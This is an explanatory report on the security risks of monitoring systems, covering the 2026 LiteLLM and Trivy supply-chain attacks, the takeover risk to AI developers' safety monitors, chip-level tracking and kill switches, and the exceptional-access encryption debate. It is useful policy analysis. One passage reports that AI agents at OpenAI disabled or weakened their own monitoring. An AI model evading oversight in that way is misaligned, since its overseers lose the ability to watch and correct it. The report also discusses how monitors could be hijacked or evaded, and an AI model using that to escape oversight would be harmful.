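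In late February 2026 somebody stole a powerful access token from Trivy's build system. Trend Micro attributes the theft to a person or group using the name MegaGame10418, while SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes it to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. The two accounts may describe the same operation. Aqua started replacing its credentials on 1 March but did not replace them all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen the new ones.

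On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the current version of the scanner, which was the malicious one. This apparently exposed a credential for publishing on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers install Python software.

Accounts of the last step conflict. SOCRadar cites one in which LiteLLM's infected build system published the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers seem to have bypassed that system and uploaded the packages directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the releases to an exposed token, which fits a direct upload better.

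The first malicious version appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. Both searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. The second version could do this even if nobody on the machine started LiteLLM.

SOCRadar says a bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The bug overloaded production machines until programs crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to the LiteLLM package.

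Of the cases here, this one best supports the claim that monitoring gives attackers another way into a system. LiteLLM ran the scanner to make its releases safer, and attackers got in through it. However, any other tool with access to the same secrets would have been just as useful to them. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes a plan to run security scans in a separate environment from the one that publishes releases, which would let the project keep the scanner without giving it access to the publishing credentials.

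### How many machines did the March releases reach?

The malicious packages stole from machines that installed them, but did not give the attackers control of every LiteLLM gateway. Organisations that ran the gateway from the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs, were safe because that image used fixed versions of its components. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe. The packages could steal every key on a programmer's laptop that installed them, even if it had never served as a gateway.

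Many victims may not have known they were installing LiteLLM, because other programs install it as a dependency. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version.

Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes he believed the packages were available. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over two hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. The two totals differ mainly because they cover different periods, since Hnyk's figures average roughly 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 800. PyPI's figures are safer to use because it runs the service and quarantined the packages itself. Neither total counts victims, since an automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

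In August 2026 news outlets reported a much more alarming figure of 2,500 organizations with exposed credentials. The title of eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) is typical, but the article says only that the releases "may have exposed" these credentials. The estimate comes from about 434,000 files that researchers believe the attackers collected from automated build systems.

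SOCRadar examined the records of 2,188 of these organisations and found that 2,085, or 95%, had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. At most 103 organisations in this dataset could therefore have been exposed first through LiteLLM. The real number could be higher, because the dataset may miss people who installed the malicious LiteLLM package on a laptop.

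SOCRadar also cautions that these are potential exposures, and that a match shows whose system a file came from but not whether anyone used the credentials in it. In the best-documented later theft, attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that they had used the Trivy compromise to get into the account.

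Everyone whose keys the attackers copied is still at risk, because removing the malicious package does not cancel a stolen key. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign.

### Attacks on the gateways themselves

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added the Trivy compromise on 26 March 2026 and later added two flaws in LiteLLM itself.

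The first LiteLLM entry dates from 8 May. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a page in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, someone without an account could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. This could lead to "unauthorised access to the proxy and the credentials it manages". The second entry followed in June and concerned a flaw that let attackers run commands, according to Help Net Security.

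These entries are better evidence of attacks on gateways than the March releases are, because the attackers targeted the gateway directly. The evidence is still thin, because a listing means only that CISA knows of at least one real attack. It does not identify the victims or show whether anybody stole logs, changed a filter or just ran up a bill.

Many owners had also failed to secure their gateways. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet. Nearly one in ten, which would be almost 300, accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz was looking for weaknesses and did not report that criminals had used these gateways.

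Wiz also found a flaw in the feature that lets organisations write their own filters. A logged-in user could exploit it to take complete control of the computer running the gateway, and perhaps reach the organisation's wider cloud systems. Filters have to inspect everything that passes through the gateway, and customisable ones also have to run code that users supply. These abilities make filters more useful to their owners, but intruders can exploit them too.

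### The October release

On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM published malicious software again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this second attack to May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and listed the key as one to cancel, but never cancelled it.

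More than four months later, an intruder used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed to propose changes to LiteLLM's code, so the team had given the system a credential for GitHub, the site where the project keeps that code. But the credential belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and carried all the owner's powers. The intruder used it to steal more credentials, including those of two engineers.

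A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release, and the intruder could act as both. Wang points out that the intruder could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's credential.

LiteLLM had begun signing its official Docker images after March so that users could check where they came from. Its official system built and signed the October release. A valid signature proved only that LiteLLM's system had produced the software, and the intruder controlled that system.

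The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and the Docker images stayed up almost an hour longer while staff woke the people who could remove them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malware also stole the AI companies' keys from the gateway's database and installed a back door. Using the official Docker image had protected gateway owners in March, but this time the image contained the malware.

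The October incident was therefore closer to a takeover of gateways than the March one, but only for those who installed the new version. According to LiteLLM, customers on its private enterprise release were not affected. Nobody has published how many gateways were infected or reported that logs were stolen, although a back door could have let the intruder read the logs.

In both attacks, an organisation knew that a credential might have leaked and did not fully replace it. Aqua's mistake lasted less than three weeks and LiteLLM's more than four months. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system between the two attacks, but the forgotten key was for a different system.

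Users could have avoided both malicious releases by waiting a few days before installing anything new, as PyPI recommends. But waiting may also delay urgent fixes. CISA, for example, gave government agencies three days to deal with the LiteLLM flaw it listed in May. To address this, PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner that looks for known flaws. Trivy is a scanner of this kind.

### Why the lack of a known takeover proves little

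AI developers' central safety monitors are new. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents is little more than a year old. Suppose that five developers each ran such a monitor and that each had a 10% chance per year of losing control of it to outsiders. If those risks were independent, there would be a 59% chance of no takeovers in the first year. A year without a takeover is therefore compatible with a risk that most companies would consider intolerable.

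A takeover might also stay secret, as the Athens taps did for months and the intrusion into Google's surveillance records did for three years. Intruders who only read a monitor's alerts, without installing anything or blocking accounts, might never cause a fault that prompts an investigation.

The known cases also overrepresent people who gain from being noticed or can't avoid it. Security researchers publish what they find, and criminals like TeamPCP advertise stolen data to sell it. Even in October, the intruder searched LiteLLM's other systems mainly for AI model access keys, which are easy to use or resell. A foreign intelligence service that copied a safety monitor's alerts would have no reason to publicise it.

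The public record counts against the stronger claim that outsiders are already hijacking these monitors regularly. OpenAI has disclosed embarrassing incidents before, so repeated takeovers would probably have left some trace. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its own AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

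## Would monitoring built into AI chips create a new weakness?

The monitors described so far are programs, which their owners can patch or replace. Some politicians and researchers want to build monitoring into the processors that run AI, where a mistake could last as long as the chip. The danger depends mainly on what the monitoring can do. Checking a chip's location would add a fairly small weakness, but requiring someone else's permission for the chip to keep running would add a serious one.

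Governments want monitoring built into AI chips partly to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In March 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

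The other reason to build monitoring into chips is to verify agreements between countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states are reluctant to limit their AI programmes without proof that others are doing the same, and that ordinary inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. A chip that could prove how its owner had used it might provide that proof without exposing those secrets.

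### Four different powers

The proposals would give chip monitoring four powers, and an attacker would gain something different from each.

| Power | What the chip would do | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answer a signal, so that a verifier can estimate its distance | A rough map of where chips are, or false reports that hide smuggled ones |
| Attestation | Give cryptographic evidence of which software it is running | Details of a customer's set-up, or false evidence that altered software is the approved version |
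| Workload metering | Count the computation that goes into an AI model | A company's or an army's AI plans, or false totals |
| Remote disabling | Stop working without permission from an authority | The ability to shut down other people's chips, or to threaten it |

An attacker could also learn who is under suspicion, but this information would mostly be in the authority's own files. Smugglers who obtained a list of failed location checks, for example, would learn which shipments investigators had noticed.

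Metering does not have to create a large store of secrets. Suppose three groups of chips perform 2, 3 and 4 trillion trillion operations to train a model. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the chips could combine their records into a single claim that training took fewer than 10 trillion trillion operations. Someone who stole that claim would learn little. But some questions, such as whether a model is "safe", may be too vague for a chip to answer automatically, so a person might have to examine the detailed records.

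### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China.

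A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 km away, or it could be nearby on a busy or roundabout connection. This ambiguity matters much more if a failed check makes the chip switch itself off than if it only leads to a phone call or an inspection.

Petrie and colleagues expect that in most cases these checks will identify only the country a chip is in. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese company that rented one in Malaysia over the internet.

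The landmark needs no remote control over the chip and never sees the customer's data. The chip could also time the signal itself and report only that it was in a permitted area, which would leave very little for a thief to steal. But the result is only as trustworthy as the protection of the chip's secret key, and Petrie and colleagues want stronger physical protection than current chips have.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

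The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The first version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification in the chips themselves.

The bill has since become looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, offered a choice of on-site audits, certification by American companies, signals to a trusted landmark, or "various other mechanisms". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 still lets the Commerce Department choose and gives it a year. The department could therefore send an auditor to a data centre with a list of serial numbers, which would add nothing to the chip for a hacker to attack. Rehman objects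 that the bill does not require these inspections to be random.

The committee voted 42–0 for the Act, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

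The named mechanisms would all detect diverted chips, but none would switch a chip off. Opponents still have some reason to see them as a first step toward mechanisms that would. The 2025 bill also called for work on additional security mechanisms, according to AGORA's summary, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, now plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

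### Nvidia's objection and its own tracking tool

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia said they did not. About a week after the summons, on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also urged American policymakers not to require such features.

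Reber argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system. He accepts software such as a phone's remote-wipe function because the owner chooses whether to use it. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

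This is a good argument against remote disabling, but it has little bearing on a location check that cannot stop the chip. Reber also lists CT scanners and air traffic radar among the uses of Nvidia's processors, whereas the Chip Security Act concerns advanced AI chips, which are mostly in data centres.

The Chinese regulator's questions suggest that a public American plan to put monitoring in chips could do harm even if no backdoor exists. Foreign customers cannot easily inspect a closed chip, and the plan gives them a reason to distrust whatever the manufacturer tells them.

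Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring those customers, because the US government had just lifted its restrictions on selling the H20 to China. According to Faisal, the company also lobbied that year to remove another chip bill from the defence package.

By late 2026 Nvidia's position had changed. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the chips' identity and location for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the move as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced senators at a hearing about smuggled chips. By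 then Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Both its objection and its change of mind suited its business, which is a reason to check its technical arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

The new requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking cannot be done. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this.

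Fleet Intelligence also departs from Reber's principle that the owner should choose, because these cloud companies can no longer do so. It does not break his rule against kill switches. When Nvidia introduced the tool as an optional service in December 2025, it said the software could read data from the chips but not change their settings.

However, the tool sends that data to an online portal that Nvidia hosts. Customers can use the portal to see where their chips physically are and examine individual machines, according to TechSpot. An intruder with wide access to it might learn where many companies keep their chips and how heavily they use them, which is considerably more than a timed signal reveals to a landmark. Nvidia has not said whether it will share the data with the US government outside of audits, according to Voltgrid News.

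### Chips that need permission to run

Researchers have mostly studied remote disabling in the form of a licence that expires. Onni Aarne and colleagues, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it an "operating license". Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called a similar system "offline licensing".

Petrie and colleagues, who include Aarne, say the licence has to expire because the owner controls which signals reach the chip. The owner could block an order to stop, but could not forge a missing renewal. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence for general use would be "effectively a remote off-switch".

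This design also makes the licensing service a target. If 100,000 chips each needed a new licence every 30 days, with expiry dates spread evenly, an attack that shut down the service for three days would stop about 10,000 of them. If each chip renewed its licence a week early, none would stop during those three days, and the operators would have a week to repair the service. Longer licences would give them more time, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

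Petrie and colleagues propose a broader system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. If someone tampered with the case, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The designers keep this mechanism apart from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

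Petrie and colleagues' own analysis supports part of Nvidia's objection. They write that whoever sets the rules for the chips could "very cheaply exert great power" over their use. If a chip had to prove its location in order to run, whoever controlled the landmarks could shut it down by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous, using landmarks from several countries and always allowing a basic set of safe uses. They also note that chips could verify claims without enforcing any rules, which would give governments no new coercive power. A government could still use the results to decide whom to punish, but it would have to act through inspectors, courts or sanctions, which are slower and more visible than refusing to renew a licence.

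Updates are another risk. Under flexHEG, a chip might stop working unless it installed new firmware (its built-in software) every three months or so. This would fix flaws quickly, but anyone who took over the update process could reach every working chip within three months. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that a valid signature is no protection when an intruder controls the system that signs the software. As safeguards, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes requiring several parties to approve each update and publishing the design so that outsiders could look for backdoors.

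Some of this risk exists without any monitoring. Many devices accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's signing system is already valuable to an attacker. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add a licence requirement to existing chips. Compulsory updates would increase the risk, because owners could no longer delay a suspicious update for long.

The safer versions would also take the longest to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in advanced AI development. Software and firmware versions would be ready sooner, but they rely on the limited protection in existing chips, including confidential computing features in which researchers have found weaknesses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licensing in parallel with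 flexHEG, partly to reduce risks from AI sooner. That may be reasonable for research, but if a government required licences on today's chips, it would create an off-switch before it had the hardware to protect it.

### How far does the Clipper chip fit?

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993. It scrambled communications, but the government could unscramble them through key escrow, a system that stored the chips' keys for official use. Reber writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in it and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

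The comparison with Clipper suits operating licences fairly well. In both systems, an authority holds secrets that give it power over other people's devices, and foreign customers have good reason to buy something else. A breach would do different damage, since stolen Clipper keys would have exposed private conversations, while an intruder in a licensing system could stop chips from working.

The comparison with wiretaps fits location checks poorly. A landmark, the server used to check a chip's location, holds no key to the customer's data, so an intruder who took it over could not read or stop anything on the chip. The comparison fits metering somewhat better, but how well depends on whether the authority receives detailed records or only a final claim.

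In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later studied police wiretap equipment, found a different problem with Clipper, which is now its best-known flaw. Users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The system could therefore fail against people determined to avoid it and still put everyone else's keys at risk. Chip monitoring could fail in a similar way. Voltgrid News relays a warning that a smuggler with enough resources could fake a chip's location. If chips also needed a licence to run, smugglers could evade the off-switch while honest owners remained subject to it.

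## Does centralising monitoring raise the risk of compromise?

An intruder in a chip-licensing service, a city's camera network or an AI provider's log store may be able to reach everything in it at once. Splitting such a system into separate parts makes a total loss much less likely, but it can make breaches more frequent, and it helps less when the parts share a flaw.

### One large store or ten small ones

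A simple model with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an organisation keeps all its monitoring records in one store. Losing them would do 100 units of damage, and intruders have a 2% chance of breaking in each year. The expected loss (the average over many years) is 2% of 100, or 2 units a year.

Suppose instead that ten operators each hold a tenth of the records, worth 10 units, and each has the same 2% risk, independent of the others. The expected loss is still 2 units a year. The chance that all ten avoid a breach that year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one. The public would hear of a breach in roughly nine times as many years, but each breach would usually expose only a tenth of the records. The chance of losing all ten stores in one year is about 1 in 100 million billion.

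Small operators may be worse at security. If each had a 6% risk, the expected loss would triple to 6 units and the chance of at least one breach would rise to 46%. Splitting the records would still protect against disaster, because the chance of losing half or more of them in one year would be about 1 in 6,600, compared with 1 in 50 for the single store.

Finally, suppose all ten operators run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in it and exploit it at all ten before anyone can install a fix. The chance of losing everything is then back up to 1%.

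| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, 2% risk | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten stores, 2% risk each | 2 | 18% | Almost zero |
| Ten stores, 6% risk each | 6 | 46% | Almost zero |
| Ten stores, 2% risk each, plus a 1% shared flaw | 3 | 19% | 1% |
| Ten stores, 6% risk each, plus a 1% shared flaw | 7 | 47% | 1% |

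Centralising therefore doesn't have to make a breach more likely, and may make one less likely, but it reliably makes the worst breach bigger. Someone who could recover from ten small losses but not from one total loss should prefer to split the records, even if that means losing more on average.

### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that a full set of records is worth exactly ten times as much as a tenth of it. In practice it may be worth more, because an intruder can compare the records with each other. If ten stores each cover ten people, 450 pairs of people have their records in the same store. If one store covers all hundred people, 4,950 pairs do. Most of those pairs would be of no interest, but one might be a suspect and an informant. If pooling raised the value of the records from 100 to 150 units, the expected loss from the single store would rise from 2 to 3. The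 FBI breach is the most relevant documented case. Anthropic's case for keeping customers' records also relies on comparing them, which is useful to defenders and thieves alike.

A more valuable store also attracts more effort from attackers. Suppose an attempted break-in costs the attacker 1 unit and succeeds 2% of the time. An attempt on the large store brings in 2 units on average, so it is worthwhile. An attempt on a small store brings in only 0.2 units, so a calculating attacker would leave it alone, and the two kinds of store would no longer face the same risk. In *Testimony for Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance*, Landau (2025) told Congress that keeping decryption keys in one place would create "a rich target", especially for a nation-state. The intrusion into Google's surveillance records fits this pattern, but the exposed cameras do not, because automated scanning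 takes so little effort that even a farmer's camera is worth trying.

But a central operator may notice intruders sooner. Suppose an intruder copies 1 unit of records a day, and a central security team finds the intruder after ten days, when 10 of its 100 units have been copied. A small operator takes months and loses all 10 of its units. Either breach now exposes 10 units, so if each store has a 2% risk of a breach each year, the single store loses an average of 0.2 units a year and the ten small ones still lose 2 in total. This advantage could outweigh everything else in the model, but only if the theft is slow. A list of surveillance targets is a small file, and an intruder could copy it in minutes. A central operator may also miss an intruder. Verkada could repair its service for every customer at once, but it failed to notice an earlier breach itself.

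### When separate systems share a flaw

The assumption that the ten stores are independent is the most likely to fail. Hikvision and Dahua cameras, Salt Typhoon and the Trivy compromise are all relevant to it, but the general problem is much older.

Abelson and colleagues give the example of OpenSSL, a program that encrypted traffic for about two-thirds of websites. Its programmers had left out an elementary check, and nobody noticed for two years. The resulting flaw, known as Heartbleed, left 17% of all websites open to data theft, even though the sites had different owners and shared no data. A shared flaw need not expose everyone who uses the software, since versions and settings differ, and Heartbleed affected about a quarter of the sites that used OpenSSL. In the model, where all ten stores run the same software, a flaw that affected the same share would expose two or three of them.

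Governments can cause shared flaws as well. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of products with strong encryption. It loosened the rules in 2000, but software continued to support weak encryption so that old devices could still connect. In 2015 researchers found that they could make many websites use it. Landau says that 36% of servers were vulnerable at the time, including those hosting the NSA's website and the FBI's site for public tips. Nobody knows whether criminals or spies exploited the flaw.

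Dividing records among ten stores would not protect any of the records if every store relied on the same broken encryption method. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

A shared flaw reduces the benefit of splitting, but it is not an argument for centralising, because one large store may well run the same software and use the same encryption. The operators could restore the benefit by choosing different products, but small organisations tend to buy whatever is popular, and a less popular product may have had less testing.

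### The argument over mandated access

The longest-running dispute about concentrated risk is over police access to encrypted messages. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company carrying it has no readable copy to hand over. Since the 1990s, governments have sought "exceptional access", a way for companies to provide readable data under a legal order.

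*Keys Under Doormats*, by Abelson and colleagues including Bellovin, Blaze and Landau, is probably the best-known case against giving authorities access to encrypted messages. It examines a common proposal in which an app encrypts each message with a new key and attaches two locked copies of that key, one for the recipient to unlock and one for an authority. Anyone who stole the authority's key could therefore read every message that had used it.

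Companies were already moving in the opposite direction by adopting forward secrecy, in which devices delete each key after use so that somebody who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An authority's key would have to keep opening old messages, which would defeat the purpose of deleting keys. Abelson and colleagues write that if the police want to look back one year, a year's worth of data is at risk. In many modern systems the same key also proves that a message is genuine, so a thief could forge messages as well as read them.

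The group also worried about insiders. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and political leaders, apparently for money. Landau adds that some 17,000 American police forces would have used the Clipper chip's key system, and somebody would have had to check that each request was real. The link between built-in access and weaker security rests on experience with complex systems and, as Landau concedes, "is not a mathematical theorem".

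Law enforcement agencies reply that courts have always been able to authorise searches, and that encryption should not put some evidence permanently out of reach. Officials call encryption that does this "warrant-proof encryption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025). James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that companies should design interception into their products because improvising it after the police arrive with a warrant would be less secure. That is a reasonable engineering point, but he did not supply a design that others could test.

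Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, came closer to doing so. Both were technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, one for protecting networks and the other for breaking codes. They rejected a government-controlled global key as "a catastrophically dumb solution". They wanted someone at the company to help carry out every request, outside experts to review any system, and some form of public audit. They also accepted that the police could not expect access every time.

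Their main example was a group chat. The company usually controls the system that decides who is in a conversation, so it could add a police participant and suppress the usual notification. The messages would still be encrypted, but the police would receive them too.

This avoids the worst danger described in *Keys Under Doormats*, because there is no master key to steal and old messages stay locked. But the company's system for deciding who belongs in a chat is still a single point of compromise. Levy and Robinson point out that a company can already harm its users in many ways, so nobody is perfectly secure today. They also say that exceptional access should not make such harm more likely or easier for an attacker to exploit, and it is doubtful that their example passes this test. It would give the company a ready-made way to hide a listener, and the Athens intruders also found a function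 that was already built. Requiring a person to act on each request would slow the police, but might not stop an intruder who controlled the software.

Schneier's *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal* (2019) says that nearly all technologists in computer security think eavesdropping features make systems less secure. Forty-seven organisations and individuals signed Franklin and Thompson's *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (2019). The British government nevertheless adopted the six principles to frame its talks with technology companies, according to *Written testimony of Chloe Squires*.

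Levy and Robinson also made a good objection to Landau's preferred alternative, in which the police hack a suspect's device under a warrant. To do this, governments need a supply of unfixed flaws. Every flaw they keep secret leaves other people's devices open to attack, and their demand for flaws supports a market that criminals can use too.

### What each side has said since Salt Typhoon

The researchers saw Salt Typhoon as the disaster they had predicted. Blaze told Congress in April 2025 that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable" (quoted in Schneier's *Arguing Against CALEA*, 2025). Blaze also said that the wiretap law had made the hack possible, according to The Washington Times (2025). This goes further than the official accounts, in which the most likely way in was ordinary network equipment. Landau's best evidence, which holds however the hackers got in, is that they could not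 read messages sent through WhatsApp, Signal or Apple's own system, because these were end-to-end encrypted.

Some governments moved towards the researchers' view. In December 2024 agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told communications companies to encrypt traffic end to end "to the maximum extent possible". The FBI was one of these agencies, but it continued to say on its website that companies should manage encryption so that they can provide readable content under a court order. Knodel (2024) reports in *The FBI Wants You to Know it Has Not Changed its Position* that Katie Noyes, an FBI section chief, said the same month that the bureau wanted encryption managed "much like in telecommunications". Telecommunications was a poor example, because news had broken two months earlier that hackers had reached the phone companies' wiretap systems.

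Britain, by contrast, secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to create a way into encrypted cloud data belonging to users worldwide, according to press reports summarised in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026). Apple had designed the service so that it held no key, so the reported order is hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's principle that a company should not have to do anything fundamentally different from what it already does. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, so it holds the keys to data they might otherwise have locked it out of. An intruder could exploit those keys even if Apple never built special access for the police. Apple filed a new legal complaint in July 2026, and in September it reportedly asked the tribunal for permission to confirm that the order exists.

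A middle position is to keep the wiretaps and secure them properly. In July 2025, EPIC and two other organisations urged the FCC to keep its ruling on carriers' security duties (EPIC, 2025). After the FCC withdrew the ruling, senators from both parties proposed voluntary best practices for carriers, with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Better security would reduce the chance of a breach, but the list of targets would be just as valuable to anyone who still got in.

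Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, warns that Congress could soon add the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defence bill. The Act is aimed at child sexual abuse material, but Mullin considers it a threat to encrypted messaging.

### Does the argument carry over to AI monitors?

An AI provider can usually monitor its own service without breaking anyone's encryption, because it already decrypts customers' requests so that the model can process them. The objection that exceptional access would undo end-to-end encryption therefore doesn't apply. By Levy and Robinson's test, checking a request as it arrives requires the provider to do little that is new. Storing the request for 30 days is a bigger change if the provider would otherwise have discarded it, as Anthropic did for customers with zero data retention.

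The objection about concentrated targets applies almost unchanged to AI monitoring. Abelson and colleagues wrote that their analysis also covers systems that give the police direct access to readable data, such as a social network's records. An AI provider's store of readable prompts attracts intruders for the same reason, whether the provider built it voluntarily or under a legal order.

Their point about looking back in time also applies here. Suppose a provider collects 1 unit of records a day. An intruder caught after one day could take 31 units if the provider keeps records for 30 days, but only 4 units, or 87% less, if it keeps them for three. But an intruder who stays for 60 days could copy each new record before the provider deleted it, and would leave with 90 units under the longer window and 63 under the shorter one, which is only 30% less. Even if the provider retained nothing,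 someone who could read the live traffic for 60 days would get 60 units. Short retention, like forward secrecy, protects past records, but only quick detection protects what customers send while the intruder is there.

Complexity is a weaker objection to AI monitors than to exceptional access. An exceptional-access mandate covering all messaging apps would involve hundreds of thousands of developers, and the police would use the access in secret. An AI provider can build one monitor for its own service, tell customers about it and pay outsiders to attack it, but it will still want to hide the exact rules from people who might evade them. Organisations that run their own filters through an AI gateway lose part of this advantage, as the LiteLLM flaws suggest.

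Police who cannot read a message may still have metadata, witnesses or the suspect's phone. But if somebody spreads an attack over many AI accounts, the provider may be the only one able to connect them. The case for central monitoring is therefore stronger for AI misuse than for ordinary crime, at least when no single conversation would reveal the misuse.

The comparison with encrypted messaging would become much closer if AI providers offered services whose contents they could not read. They might then want to check requests on the customer's device before encryption. Governments and companies have considered this approach, called "client-side scanning", for messages and photographs. Apple began to develop such a system but abandoned it. In 2021 the British government funded five prototypes. Landau reports that their evaluators concluded that nobody can guarantee messages stay confidential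 if software inspects everything before encrypting it. The evaluators had no access to the projects' experimental data, so they could not measure how often the tools made mistakes.

### Why the public record is a poor guide

A breach of a monitoring system produces victims, investigations and headlines, but when monitoring prevents a crime, there may be nothing to report, and the people it protected may never find out. Published cases are therefore a biased sample, and anyone who judges monitoring by them will tend to underrate it.

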